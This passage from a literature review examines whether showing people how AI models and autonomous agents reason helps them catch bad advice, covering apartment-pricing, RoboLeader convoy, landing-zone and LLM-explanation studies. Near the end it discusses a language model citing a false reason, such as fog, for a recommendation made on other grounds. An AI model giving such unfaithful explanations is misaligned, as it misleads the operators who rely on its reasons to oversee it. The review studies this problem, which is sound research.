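Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, offer much stronger evidence that showing people how a model works can do harm. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in all and registered their hypotheses before each one. The participants, online workers in the United States, used a model to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

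The model was a weighted sum, like the truck model. The small version used only bathrooms and floor area, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The large version used six more features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the weights (the "clear" model), while others saw only the predicted price (the "black box"). Everybody saw all eight facts about each apartment. With one exception near the end, the researchers had chosen apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so the presentation was nearly the only difference between groups.

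In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments whose real prices they then learned. For each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two were unusual one-bedroom apartments, one with two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers had made up, with three. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced both far too high.

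People who saw the small, clear model learned how it worked and were the best at guessing its predictions, but they gained nothing else from it. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the large black-box model. Any version of the model made people more accurate than having none, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied its prices.

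On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights corrected the model's price less than people who didn't, so their estimates were worse. The result for the two-bathroom apartment was less clear, because the groups did not differ on the registered measure, which was distance from the model's price. But a later analysis showed that people who saw the weights missed the true price by more than people who didn't, and that people with no model came closest.

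| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Did people with a clear model correct the three-bathroom price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, near the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No reliable difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no reliable difference with it |

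In the first two experiments, people who saw the large model with all eight weights made the least accurate guesses about the model's output for ordinary apartments, and the least accurate estimates of the real prices. Even people who saw no weights guessed the model's output more accurately. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, but it appeared in both experiments.

### Whether overload was the cause

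Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers on the screen kept people from noticing the odd ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. They also suggest that anchoring played a part, meaning that people's estimates were pulled toward a number they already had in mind. People who understood the clear model correctly predicted its inflated price, and that prediction was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People with the black box had predicted a lower price, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, and that lower number pulled their own estimate down.

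The third experiment fits both explanations. Participants had already examined each apartment without seeing any weights, and the number on the screen was their own earlier estimate of the price. To separate the two explanations, the researchers removed the guessing step from the fourth experiment, which also removed the anchor, and showed half the participants a message in red that the apartment had "an unusual combination" of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with the clear model again corrected less than people with the black-box model, so anchoring on one's own guess can't fully explain the effect. Among participants who saw the message, the gap between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

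Finding a significant gap in one group but not in another does not show that the gap changed. The researchers made up two apartments. For the first, the gap vanished (*t* = −0.004 with the message, −3.65 without). For the second, an even stranger 350-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms, it shrank (*t* = −1.64 with the message, −3.51 without). If the standard errors were about equal, dividing the change in *t* by √2 gives a rough test of whether the message altered the gap. The result is 2.6 for the first apartment and 1.3 for the second, against the usual threshold of 1.96. The message clearly closed the gap for the first apartment but may not have done so for the second.

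Besides directing attention to the layout, the text asked participants to take it "into consideration when making predictions", which amounts to an instruction to adjust the price. Someone who had already noticed the third bathroom and trusted the model anyway would have responded to that instruction too.

The failure to correct large mistakes in the fourth experiment is also hard to attribute to overload, because that experiment used only the small model. Its clear version added two weights and a constant to the screen, a modest load even for a memory of four items. If overload were the cause, people should have caught far fewer large mistakes with eight weights than with two, but in the earlier experiments the number of features had no strong effect. Eight weights did hurt people's judgments more than two on ordinary apartments, where overload is a plausible explanation, but the failure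 to correct large mistakes seems to have a different cause.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report no measure of workload, reading time or gaze, so they infer overload from the prices people gave. They hedge this inference ("seemingly due to information overload"), and citing it without the "seemingly" would overstate it. The harm is well established for this task, since it appeared in three of the four experiments.

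The weights did help the researchers, who had training and no deadline. They used the weights to pick the unusual apartments, because a model that adds a fixed $350,000 per bathroom will obviously misprice a small apartment with three. The operator in the time budget could use the weights the same way before his shift.

### The theory of autonomy depletion

In January 2026 Margondai and Mouloua proposed a mathematical account of why explanations sometimes help and sometimes harm. Their central variable is autonomy, *A*, a person's sense of control over the decision, and they compare it to a battery. In their account, reading explanations prompts people to question their own judgement, which uses up working memory and reduces their sense of control. When autonomy falls to a certain threshold, the person stops using the system.

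The amount of information on display, *I*, runs from 0 to 5. Autonomy changes over time according to

d*A* = μ(*I*) *A* d*t* + σ *A* d*W*, where μ(*I*) = 0.10 − 0.05*I* − 0.01*I*²

The term μ is the trend. The second term adds random ups and downs in attention, with σ set at 0.20. The trend is +0.04 at *I* = 1, so the battery slowly charges, and −0.26 at *I* = 4, so it drains. The trend turns negative at about *I* = 1.53.

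The boundary depends on working-memory capacity, *WM*, so that people with more capacity hold out longer:

*B* = 0.9 − 0.1 × *WM*

A person with a capacity of four items gives up when autonomy has fallen from its starting value of 1 to 0.5. The expected time until then is ln(1/*B*) / (σ²/2 − μ). At *I* = 4 that is 0.693 / 0.28, or about 2.5 units of ten minutes each, so the theory predicts that such a person will give up after some 25 minutes of heavy explanation. Decision quality has a formula of its own:

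*Q*(*I*) = 10 × *I* × e^(−0.04*I*²)

Margondai and Mouloua have so far tested the theory only in simulation. They generated 5,000 random paths per condition from these equations and compared them with the averages that the same equations imply. The two agreed within a few per cent, which shows that the algebra and programming are consistent but is not evidence that people behave this way. They say that tests of four of their five predictions on human participants are under way.

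The inverted U is also an assumption of the theory rather than a result. It is built into the formula for *Q*, in which the factor *I* makes quality rise and the exponential makes it fall again. *Q* also doesn't depend on *A*, so in the model a person whose sense of control has collapsed decides exactly as well as before until he stops using the system. Depletion only adds distress, which is counted separately, and ends the session early. This is odd in a theory meant to explain why decisions get worse.

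Some of Margondai and Mouloua's published numbers don't match their equations. They report that quality peaks at *I* = 2, but their formula and parameters put the peak at 1/√0.08, or about 3.5. After 100 minutes without any explanation, average autonomy is 2.7 by their formula but 1.27 in their table. The scale of *I* also has no unit, so a designer could not tell whether a given screen is a 2 or a 4.

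Their summary of earlier research needs correcting in two places. They credit the physicians' scores for global and local explanations (55% and 81–87%) to Wanner and colleagues. According to its abstract, *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* (Wanner, Herm and colleagues, 2021) compared how end users perceived five algorithms on four datasets. The abstract mentions neither physicians nor a contrast between global and local explanations. The figures match Herm's experiment, in which 246 medical students judged whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19.

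| What Herm's students saw | Correct | Median effort (1–7) | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 49% | 6 | 73 |
| How the model works overall | 55% | 5 | 52 |
| What change would alter the result | 65% | 5 | 50 |
| Similar cases | 68% | 4 | 60 |
| Why not the other answer | 81% | 3 | 39 |
| Why this answer | 87% | 2 | 35 |

Margondai and Mouloua leave out the table's top row, and that row reverses the lesson. Students did worst, took longest and reported the most effort when they had no explanation. The global explanation helped little, and its advantage of 14 correct answers out of 246 could be chance, but nothing in the table suggests it did harm. These results aren't strong evidence for explanations in general, since students who score 49% on a yes-or-no question are guessing, and almost any hint about where to look will help them. A distracting display could hurt an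 experienced radiologist's performance more.

Margondai and Mouloua also cite Buçinca and colleagues for "large-scale" evidence of an inverted U. In that experiment, 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The researchers varied whether and when the AI's suggestion appeared, and in one version added its confidence, but they did not compare increasing amounts of detail, so their results can't show an inverted U. Participants who immediately received a suggestion with its explanation also found the task easier than those who worked alone (2.9 against 3.7 on a five-point difficulty scale).

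### Overload and three rival causes

If operators catch fewer of a model's mistakes after its weights are added to their screen, there are several possible explanations. One is overload, where they try to take in everything and run out of time or memory. It is equally possible that they had capacity to spare but were distracted by the wrong thing, which can happen with as few as two weights. A third explanation is false reassurance, where seeing the model's workings makes it seem more competent, so operators scrutinize it less. Finally, the content may be ambiguous, so that even operators with plenty of time draw the wrong conclusion from it.

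The results of the meal experiment fit reassurance or laziness better than overload. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion and explanation at once picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people without AI, yet they rated the task as easier. Participants who found the task harder tended to do better when the AI was wrong, which is the opposite of what overload predicts. Since nobody in the experiment received a suggestion without an explanation, the suggestion alone may have caused the drop in accuracy.

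The apartment experiments provide little evidence that a clear model reassured people. People with the small, clear model were a quarter of a point more confident in its predictions, on a five-point scale, than people with the large black box, but the difference did not reappear in the second experiment. Ambiguity may explain some of the trouble with the eight-weight model, which subtracted money for each additional room. The subtraction made sense as a correction for the overlap between rooms and bedrooms, but it looked like an error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that it may have led people to follow the model less, which would explain poor estimates on ordinary apartments. It can't explain why people followed the clear model too closely on unusual ones.

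A researcher could separate the four causes by varying the time allowed and asking participants, after the last case, how many bathrooms the apartment had. (Asking earlier would warn them to look.)

| Cause | With twice the time | Memory of the odd fact | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | People catch more mistakes | Poor | High workload, slow responses to a second task |
| Distraction | Little change | Poor | Few glances at the odd fact, ordinary workload |
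| False reassurance | Little change | Often good | More confidence in the model, fewer checks |
| Ambiguous content | Some improvement at most | Good | Wrong or conflicting answers about what the weights mean |

No single column can show whether an operator was distracted or reassured, because a reassured operator may stop looking at the case altogether and so remember as little as a distracted one. To distinguish the two, the researcher could replace the weights with equally prominent numbers unrelated to the model, such as the listing number and the postcode. These would distract people about as much but give them little reason to trust the model.

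Some common measurements would be misleading. A short response time may mean that the display was clear or, as Herm points out, that people relied on the explanation without thinking. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports that asking participants to think aloud can change how they allocate their mental effort, which may distort a test of whether they feel swamped. Eye tracking and a question at the end interfere less.

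The right design change depends on the cause. Extra time or a shorter display will help an overloaded operator. A distracted operator may benefit if the display hides the weights until he asks for them. An operator who has stopped checking because the system looks competent will probably use any extra time for something else.

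## Operators supervising autonomous vehicles and software agents

Much of the military research on transparency concerns people who supervise uncrewed vehicles or the software that directs them. The software proposes a course of action or is already carrying one out. Unlike someone estimating an apartment price, the operator has to decide whether to step in while messages keep arriving and there is other work to do.

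### The SAT model and its three levels

Many of these experiments follow the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. In this literature, an agent is a robot or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. Chen's team sorted what an operator needs to know about an agent into three levels, based on the psychologist Mica Endsley's three parts of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints and trade-offs it considered. Level 3 adds the outcomes it expects and how uncertain they are.

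*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group (DST), describes how experimenters designed screens based on these levels. The table shows one screen for a ground robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers, and typical text from software that plans missions for uncrewed vehicles.

| Level | The squad robot's screen | Text in the planning software |
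|---|---|---|
| 1. Current goals and actions | A map with the robot's position, its camera picture, its status and its resources | Search sector A1 |
| 2. Reasoning | Adds an icon for the reason behind the robot's action | Hawk is the fastest aircraft, and Panther can avoid pedestrians |
| 3. Projected outcomes and uncertainty | Adds one to three red blocks for the resources the robot expects to use | Hawk should arrive first, but the length of the search is uncertain |

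On the robot's screen, a half-transparent block stands for uncertainty. One solid block followed by one half-transparent block means the robot will use at least a small amount of resources, and possibly a moderate amount.

None of the three levels includes source code or training data. The most technical information in these experiments was the weights that some planning displays gave to factors such as time and fuel, so good results are weak evidence on whether operators should see the algorithm.

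Joseph Lyons, who proposed a model of transparency in 2013, goes further and argues that operators should understand how a robot analyses its data. His example is a robot that combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors to locate emergencies. If someone tampers with the sensors, an operator who knows where the robot gets its information will know to take over. This is a good argument for teaching operators about a system's inputs before a mission, but the experiments in Bhaskara's review tested other kinds of information.

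Chen's team suggests that an operator in a hurry may need to see only the proposed action and its likely outcome, rather than all three levels. Bhaskara notes that nobody had tested this, or whether time pressure would cancel the benefits of transparency.

### Choosing between two plans

The most favourable result comes from Mercado and colleagues (2016), whose participants sent uncrewed vehicles on missions with an agent's help. For each mission, the agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a backup. Participants had to compare the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and consider messages about the commander's intent and the vehicles' state, which sometimes made Plan B the right choice.

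The simplest display showed only the agent's plan. A more detailed one added the agent's reasons, in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart whose wedges represented factors such as speed. The most detailed display also showed the agent's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

| Display | Accepted right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Gap in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 31 points |
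| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 54 points |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 70 points |

(Bhaskara gives the second and third rows. The first follows from the reported gains of 11 and 12 points, and the last column is the acceptance rate for right advice minus the rate for wrong advice.)

Disclosure made Mercado's participants more willing to accept right advice and less willing to accept wrong advice, whereas the fullest display in the used-car experiment described earlier raised acceptance of both. Adding uncertainty information increased correct rejections by 14 points, which was statistically significant, and correct acceptances by two points, which was not. Participants took no longer to decide and reported no more workload.

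Participants trusted the agent's decisions more with the most detailed display than with the least detailed one. As Mercado's team had expected, their trust in the agent's information did not change, because the information supporting each recommendation was accurate even when the recommendation was wrong. This accuracy probably matters for the main result too, since an operator who reads that the plan depends on the fog can check the fog, but might check the wrong thing if the agent misreported its reasons.

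Stowers and colleagues ran a similar planning task with displays that showed the system's reasons, then added predictions, then uncertainty. In their 2016 account, the display with uncertainty produced the most correct acceptances and the lowest usability ratings, but they reported no significance tests for either result. In a later report (2020), performance rose with transparency but responses slowed. Mercado's result on response time therefore doesn't hold everywhere, and someone designing for a 50-second decision cycle would need to measure the delay.

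### Following what a robot is doing

The benefit is harder to find when the operator only monitors. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students watched the simulated squad robot and answered questions about its activities. One group saw the robot's current status, a second also saw which parts of the terrain helped or hindered it, and a third saw projections and uncertainty as well. The groups didn't differ reliably in their answers or their workload. Trust rose over the session only in the second group.

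Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) used the same kind of robot but tested four displays, separating predictions from uncertainty. People who saw predictions answered questions about the robot's reasoning better than people who saw only its status and reasons. On questions about what would happen next, they did better than both groups whose displays showed less. Adding uncertainty produced no measurable further gain. Results for trust were similar. Workload was the same across the four displays.

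Bhaskara takes this as support for the idea that operators can have too much information. But the groups shown and not shown uncertainty information did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that this information did any harm. The gain from predictions should also be discounted somewhat, because it is easier to say what a robot expects when its expectations are on the screen, and nobody in the experiment had to use that knowledge to accept or reject a plan.

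### The first RoboLeader experiment

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, asked whether seeing an agent's reasons makes operators less complacent. They ran two experiments with 60 people each, recruited at the University of Central Florida and aged 21 on average. After about 90 minutes of training, each person supervised a convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and an uncrewed ground vehicle through three half-hour missions. Participants watched the camera feeds for threats and read messages from command, which arrived about every 30 seconds and were sometimes meant for other units.

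In each mission, an agent called RoboLeader recommended six detours around hazards, two of them wrongly. A recommendation could be wrong because, for instance, command had reported that the hazard had cleared and the original route was safe. Over three missions, each person received 12 right recommendations and six wrong ones. Everybody had the information needed to choose correctly without RoboLeader.

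The researchers divided participants into three groups of 20. One group saw only RoboLeader's recommendation to change route. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third saw the reason and how long ago RoboLeader had received the report, such as one hour. The second experiment gave new participants the same three kinds of display, but with more information about the roads and longer messages.

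| Group | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Right advice rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) | Trust (12–84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no reasons | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 | 58.6 |
| Experiment 1, reasons | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 | 54.4 |
| Experiment 1, reasons and report times | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 | 61.6 |
| Experiment 2, no reasons | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2, reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 | 51.8 |
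| Experiment 2, reasons and report times | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, people who saw no reasons for the recommendations accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Adding reasons cut this to less than a fifth, and adding report times as well raised it to 44%. Both changes were statistically significant. The improvement in total scores from adding reasons just missed significance (*p* = .053), and the decline after adding report times was far from significant.

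The group that saw reasons without report times made the best decisions but trusted RoboLeader the least, significantly less than the group that saw both. It also gave the system the lowest usability rating, 40.8 out of 56, compared with 46.8 from the group that saw no reasons and 45.8 from the group that saw both. A team choosing among these displays by user ratings would have rejected the one that led to the best decisions. Wright and colleagues suggest that seeing reasons made people more critical of each recommendation, which would explain both the lower ratings and the better decisions.

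### Why a report time undid the benefit

Wright and colleagues had predicted that performance would improve when operators were given reasons, then fall as they became overloaded. Performance did fall, but there was little sign of overload. Neither the workload questionnaire nor the eye-tracking measures showed a reliable difference between the groups. People who also saw report times tended to report less time pressure and frustration than people given reasons alone, and they were better at answering questions about objects and people around the convoy.

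Participants were not short of time when choosing, either. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, after which the simulation paused until they accepted or rejected it. On average they took about eight seconds to decide, whichever message they saw. Under these conditions, one more number on the screen should not have overwhelmed anyone.

Wright and colleagues' other explanation, ambiguity, fits better. Participants knew that the number referred to the age of the report, but nobody had told them how to use it. A four-hour-old report of fog could be a reason to distrust the detour or just the latest news available, and people seem to have interpreted such reports differently. Six of the 20 people who saw report times got all 18 decisions right, which is half of all the perfect scores in the experiment. Two others in the same group accepted every wrong recommendation, which nobody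 who saw only the reasons did.

The time stamp may also have falsely reassured participants. It makes a message look careful and official, and trust was highest in the group that saw it. The researchers didn't ask participants how they interpreted the times, so the experiment can't separate the effect of false reassurance from that of ambiguity.

"Complacency" may also be too harsh a word for some of the mistakes. The researchers had told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the original route, so people who accepted an unnecessary detour were taking no extra risk as far as they knew, and may have been cautious. Every group got the same instruction, so it doesn't explain the effect of the reasons, but it does make accepting a detour look more sensible than it would if the detour might be mined.

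### The second experiment, with better-informed operators

In the second experiment, the map showed hazards on the detour as well as on the original route. RoboLeader's messages were also longer. Those that included reasons listed each hazard on both routes and the weight RoboLeader had given it. The fullest version again added report times.

Showing people the agent's reasons now made almost no difference. People who didn't see them accepted only one wrong recommendation in six, so there was little room for improvement. However, they also rejected nearly a third of the right recommendations, compared with 7% in the first experiment. In her dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) notes that the extra information led people to reject more recommendations regardless of how much of the agent's reasoning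 they saw. This is probably because the map now showed reasons against the detour, whereas before it had shown only reasons for it.

Knowing more about the roads did not produce better decisions overall. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 12 out of 18, and these participants averaged a little over 13. All three groups scored lower than the matching groups in the first experiment, though the difference was statistically reliable only for people who saw reasons without report times.

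The clearest comparison is the gap between how often operators accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. Calculated from the averages in the table, when the map showed more, this gap rose from 39 points to 52 for operators given no reasons, fell from 72 to 53 for those given reasons, and stayed at about 50 for those given reasons and report times. Wright and colleagues conclude that giving operators more information about their surroundings may reduce the harm from badly chosen transparency. These figures support that only weakly, since the better-informed operators accepted less wrong advice mainly because they accepted less advice of any kind.

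In the second experiment, the group that saw the fullest display had a slightly higher average score than any other group, although Wright and colleagues also report that this display reduced performance. The group's increase in wrong acceptances was not significant. It did spot fewer threats on the cameras than the group shown reasons alone (40.3 against 47.7, *p* = .052). This result looks most like overload, although the fullest display added only the report times to the messages.

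In both experiments, the two groups that saw reasons differed only in whether they also saw report times. The report times added 1.5 wrong acceptances out of six in the first experiment and 0.6 in the second. The average, with more weight given to the more precise result, is about 0.9, with a margin of error of about 0.7. The report times therefore probably did harm, but less than the first experiment suggests. People who saw them also rejected correct advice less often, which offset some of the harm.

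### Amount and kind of information

The amount of information does not easily explain these results. A phrase of a few words cut wrong acceptances by about two-thirds, but adding a single number then reversed most of that gain. In the second experiment, messages that were several times as long and included weights hardly changed the decisions.

The results make more sense if the useful items are those that show an operator what to check. "Dense fog" points him to the latest message from command about fog, and the uncertainty line in Mercado's planner points him to the assumption most likely to be wrong. When a recommendation comes without a reason, he has to work out which of several icons and messages is relevant.

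By this standard, a report time could be useful too. If command's message about the fog is newer than RoboLeader's report, the report is out of date and the operator should follow command. Participants would have needed to know that rule, or a similar one, before the mission. A sentence of training might have made the report time helpful rather than harmful, but Wright and colleagues didn't test this.

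An earlier route-planning study by Wright's team (2015) had less clear results. Participants guided a team of soldiers with a robot and tried to save fuel and battery power. They used less fuel when the display gave reasons as well as colour-coded routes. Adding a chart of predicted consumption increased their fuel use again, although it should have helped them save fuel. Battery use didn't differ, and an experiment without the robot found no differences at all. The result may be due to chance, or the chart may have been hard to read. Either way, it is difficult to predict which information will help.

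Blaming poor performance on ambiguity can be circular, as with the inverted U. A researcher who calls an item ambiguous because it lowered performance has only renamed the result. To avoid this, researchers can ask a separate group of operators what the item means before testing it. If those operators disagree, designers have grounds to predict that the item will lower performance.

### A helicopter landing zone

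The Netherlands Aerospace Centre compared four increasingly detailed interfaces for software that helps choose a helicopter landing zone. The two most detailed did best. This appears to be evidence against the concern that more detail overloads operators, and the task is closer to real military work than a search for a fictional boat.

The study is small, with eight participants and no significance tests. If the four interfaces had been equally good, the two most detailed would still have ranked in the top two one time in six. The software also used fixed rules, so its designers could state exactly why it had preferred a site, which would have been harder with a neural network.

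The less detailed screens also left out facts that participants needed for the decision. If one pilot sees the slope of each site and another doesn't, the first will probably choose better, but he could have read the slope from a map without any AI. Only a comparison in which everyone sees the slope can show whether the software's reasoning adds anything. The RoboLeader experiments avoided this problem because even the least detailed display gave operators all the facts.

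### Why the reviews disagree

Reviewers have reached different conclusions about this research. Bhaskara (2017) reviewed five studies and found that showing operators a system's reasons generally improved performance, that adding further information did not reliably improve it more, and that results for trust and usability were inconsistent. Van de Merwe and colleagues (2024) reviewed 17 experiments and reported a promising effect on situation awareness and performance without added workload. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) also reported benefits in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. But Rajabiyazdi (2023), pooling ten studies, could not establish that transparency improves performance on average.

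These verdicts contradict each other less than they seem to. Rajabiyazdi's result is consistent with an average gain of zero but does not prove it. With few participants and varied tasks, a real gain can easily fail to show up in the average.

As an illustration, take ten experiments that each compare two groups of 20 people. Suppose the true gain averages 0.3 standard deviations but varies from task to task, with a spread of 0.5. Chance adds an error of about √(2/20) = 0.32 to each experiment's estimate. The standard error of the pooled average is then

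√((0.32² + 0.5²) / 10) ≈ 0.19

and the 95% margin is about 0.37 on either side. A typical result would be 0.3 ± 0.37, a range that includes zero. Yet about seven of the ten experiments would favour transparency. A reviewer who describes the direction of the results would report a promising trend, and one who pools them would report no established gain, from exactly the same studies.

The reviews also average studies that measured different outcomes, such as correct rejections, fuel and whether participants could predict a robot's next action. The fullest display did best in Mercado's experiment, but the middle one did best in the first RoboLeader experiment. Comparing the barest display with the fullest therefore shows a large gain in Mercado's experiment and very little in the RoboLeader one, while comparing the barest with the middle display shows a gain in both. "High transparency" meant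 displaying uncertainty in Mercado's study, predictions in Selkowitz's and report times in Wright's, so an average across studies with that label has no clear meaning for a designer.

Many of the experiments also share authors and equipment. Chen, whose team proposed the SAT model, co-wrote the squad-robot report and the RoboLeader report. A dozen experiments from a few related laboratories are weaker evidence than a dozen independent ones, though this overlap is no reason to doubt the results, several of which went against the authors' predictions.

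The studies agree more strongly on workload. Mercado, Selkowitz, Boyce and Wright all tested for an increase, and none found a reliable one. With 20 people per group, they could have missed a moderate increase, though in both RoboLeader experiments the average workload score was lowest with the fullest display. There is little support, at least for displays of this size, for the common worry that reading the system's reasons will exhaust operators.

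### How far student operators and scripted agents limit the findings

Most participants were students or other young adults with a couple of hours' practice, and the researchers dismissed five people from the two RoboLeader experiments for falling asleep. Soldiers would know the terrain and care more about the result, so they might make better use of a reason such as "dense fog", though they might also have less patience with it. Experience of warfare wouldn't necessarily tell them how to treat an unexplained report time, so the students may be a fair guide to how soldiers would respond to one.

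A more serious limitation is that the agents were scripted. Wright's team decided in advance when RoboLeader would be wrong and made sure that other information on the screen would reveal each mistake. In the field, the software may make a mistake that no sensor or message contradicts. An operator who checks the source behind a well-chosen reason will then find the same error there.

RoboLeader was also wrong a third of the time, which gave participants good reason to keep checking. Wright and colleagues list consistent reliability among the conditions that encourage complacency. An operator whose agent makes one mistake in 200 recommendations may stop reading its reasons long before the mistake occurs. Short laboratory sessions, in which an error occurs about every 15 minutes, can't show how long the benefit of reasons would last.

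A learned agent's explanations can also be unfaithful, as discussed earlier. The researchers wrote RoboLeader's reasons along with its recommendations, so the two always matched. But if a language model recommends a detour for some other reason and cites fog, an operator who checks and finds fog will probably accept the detour anyway.

Experiments that test the SAT levels with learned agents or language models are still hard to find. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) uses a similar setting, in which people supervise two simulated ground vehicles, take over at obstacles and count objects in pictures as a second task. But it compares three ways of training the team (a virtual spectator interface, a screen recording and a verbal description) and doesn't vary the reasons an operator sees while deciding whether to accept a plan.

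Researchers could fairly easily design a direct replication that keeps the convoy task, replaces RoboLeader with a language model, and records which of the model's reasons were true and relevant to its choice. They could then compare operators who saw a faithful reason for a wrong recommendation with those who saw an unfaithful one. If only the first group caught more mistakes than operators who saw no reasons, the benefits in Mercado's and Wright's experiments would depend on faithful reasons, which designers of learned systems can't yet take for granted.

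## Whether explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad

An explanation such as "dense fog" improves an operator's judgement only if it widens the gap between how often he accepts right recommendations and how often he accepts wrong ones. An explanation that raises or lowers both rates equally does not help him tell them apart.

Accuracy alone can't show whether an explanation helps people tell good advice from bad, because blind acceptance also raises accuracy when the AI is right more often than the person. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone beat both the unaided person and the team. They therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants, so that always accepting its advice wouldn't raise participants' accuracy on average. The tasks came from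 three datasets and included judging the sentiment of a text and answering logic questions. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations didn't add to this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a similar result from a simpler design. Some participants worked without AI, some saw its predictions, and some saw its predictions with reasons. Seeing the predictions tended to help, but adding reasons gave no particular further benefit.

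### Explanations written by language models

A language model can generate a written argument for its answer, which non-experts find much easier to read than a chart of weights. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tests whether this helps people judge the AI's advice. In its first experiment, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles, each a grid with one panel missing, by working out the rule that linked the other panels. They first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a short written argument or a heatmap showing which parts of the picture most affected the AI's answer.

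| Stage | Correct | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy without making them more confident. The explanation led to a small but statistically significant rise in confidence, with no improvement in accuracy.

The explanations made little difference in the 206 cases where a student first disagreed with the AI. The published percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of these cases and wrong in 98. When the AI was right, students were correct in 70 cases after seeing its answer and in 67 after seeing the explanation. When it was wrong, they were correct in 33 cases both times. Some students may have changed their minds in opposite directions, but the explanations did not increase the total number of correct answers in either group.

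By the time they saw an explanation, the students had already committed to an answer twice, which may have made them reluctant to change it. A second experiment, with 100 students in five groups, avoided this by showing everything at once. The AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. Students without AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no reliable differences among them. Students who saw written explanations took the AI's answer 84% of the time when it was right. When it was wrong, they found the correct answer only 16% of the time, the lowest rate of the four AI groups, although the differences just missed significance (*p* = .055).

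A more forceful argument might make people more compliant or more suspicious. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people recruited online in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Marusich works at the US Army Research Laboratory, but the tasks were civilian. Half the participants judged whether a student would pass a course, and half judged whether a person earned more than a certain income. A language model gave them predictions that were right about 70% of the time. Participants saw the prediction alone or with an explanation written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right.

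Accuracy didn't differ reliably between the four styles of advice, but participants followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Accuracy may not have improved because, in an exploratory analysis, explanations raised acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones.

Reliance seemed to fall back when the text was written to be extremely persuasive, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. The researchers had expected more persuasion to increase reliance and lower accuracy. People also took much longer to decide. Timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared, word by word, so this delay came on top of most of the reading time. A persuasive explanation would be a poor use of time for an operator with 50 seconds per decision.

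### The evidence in favour

In the used-car experiment described earlier, explanations improved accuracy from about 62% to about 65%. Mishra and colleagues estimate that they raised the odds of a correct decision, meaning the ratio of right decisions to wrong ones, by 16% (odds ratio 1.16, 95% interval 1.00 to 1.33). The researchers had predicted a benefit in advance and used a one-sided test, which gave *p* = .025. The lower end of the two-sided interval is 1.00, which would mean no effect.

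The improvement came from cases where the AI was right. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They also reduced overrides of wrong advice from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could easily be chance. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice therefore widened from about 10 points to 12. But a test found no sign that explanations affected responses to right and wrong advice differently (*p* ≈ .4), and Mishra and colleagues say their result shouldn't be taken as evidence that people got better at telling the two apart.

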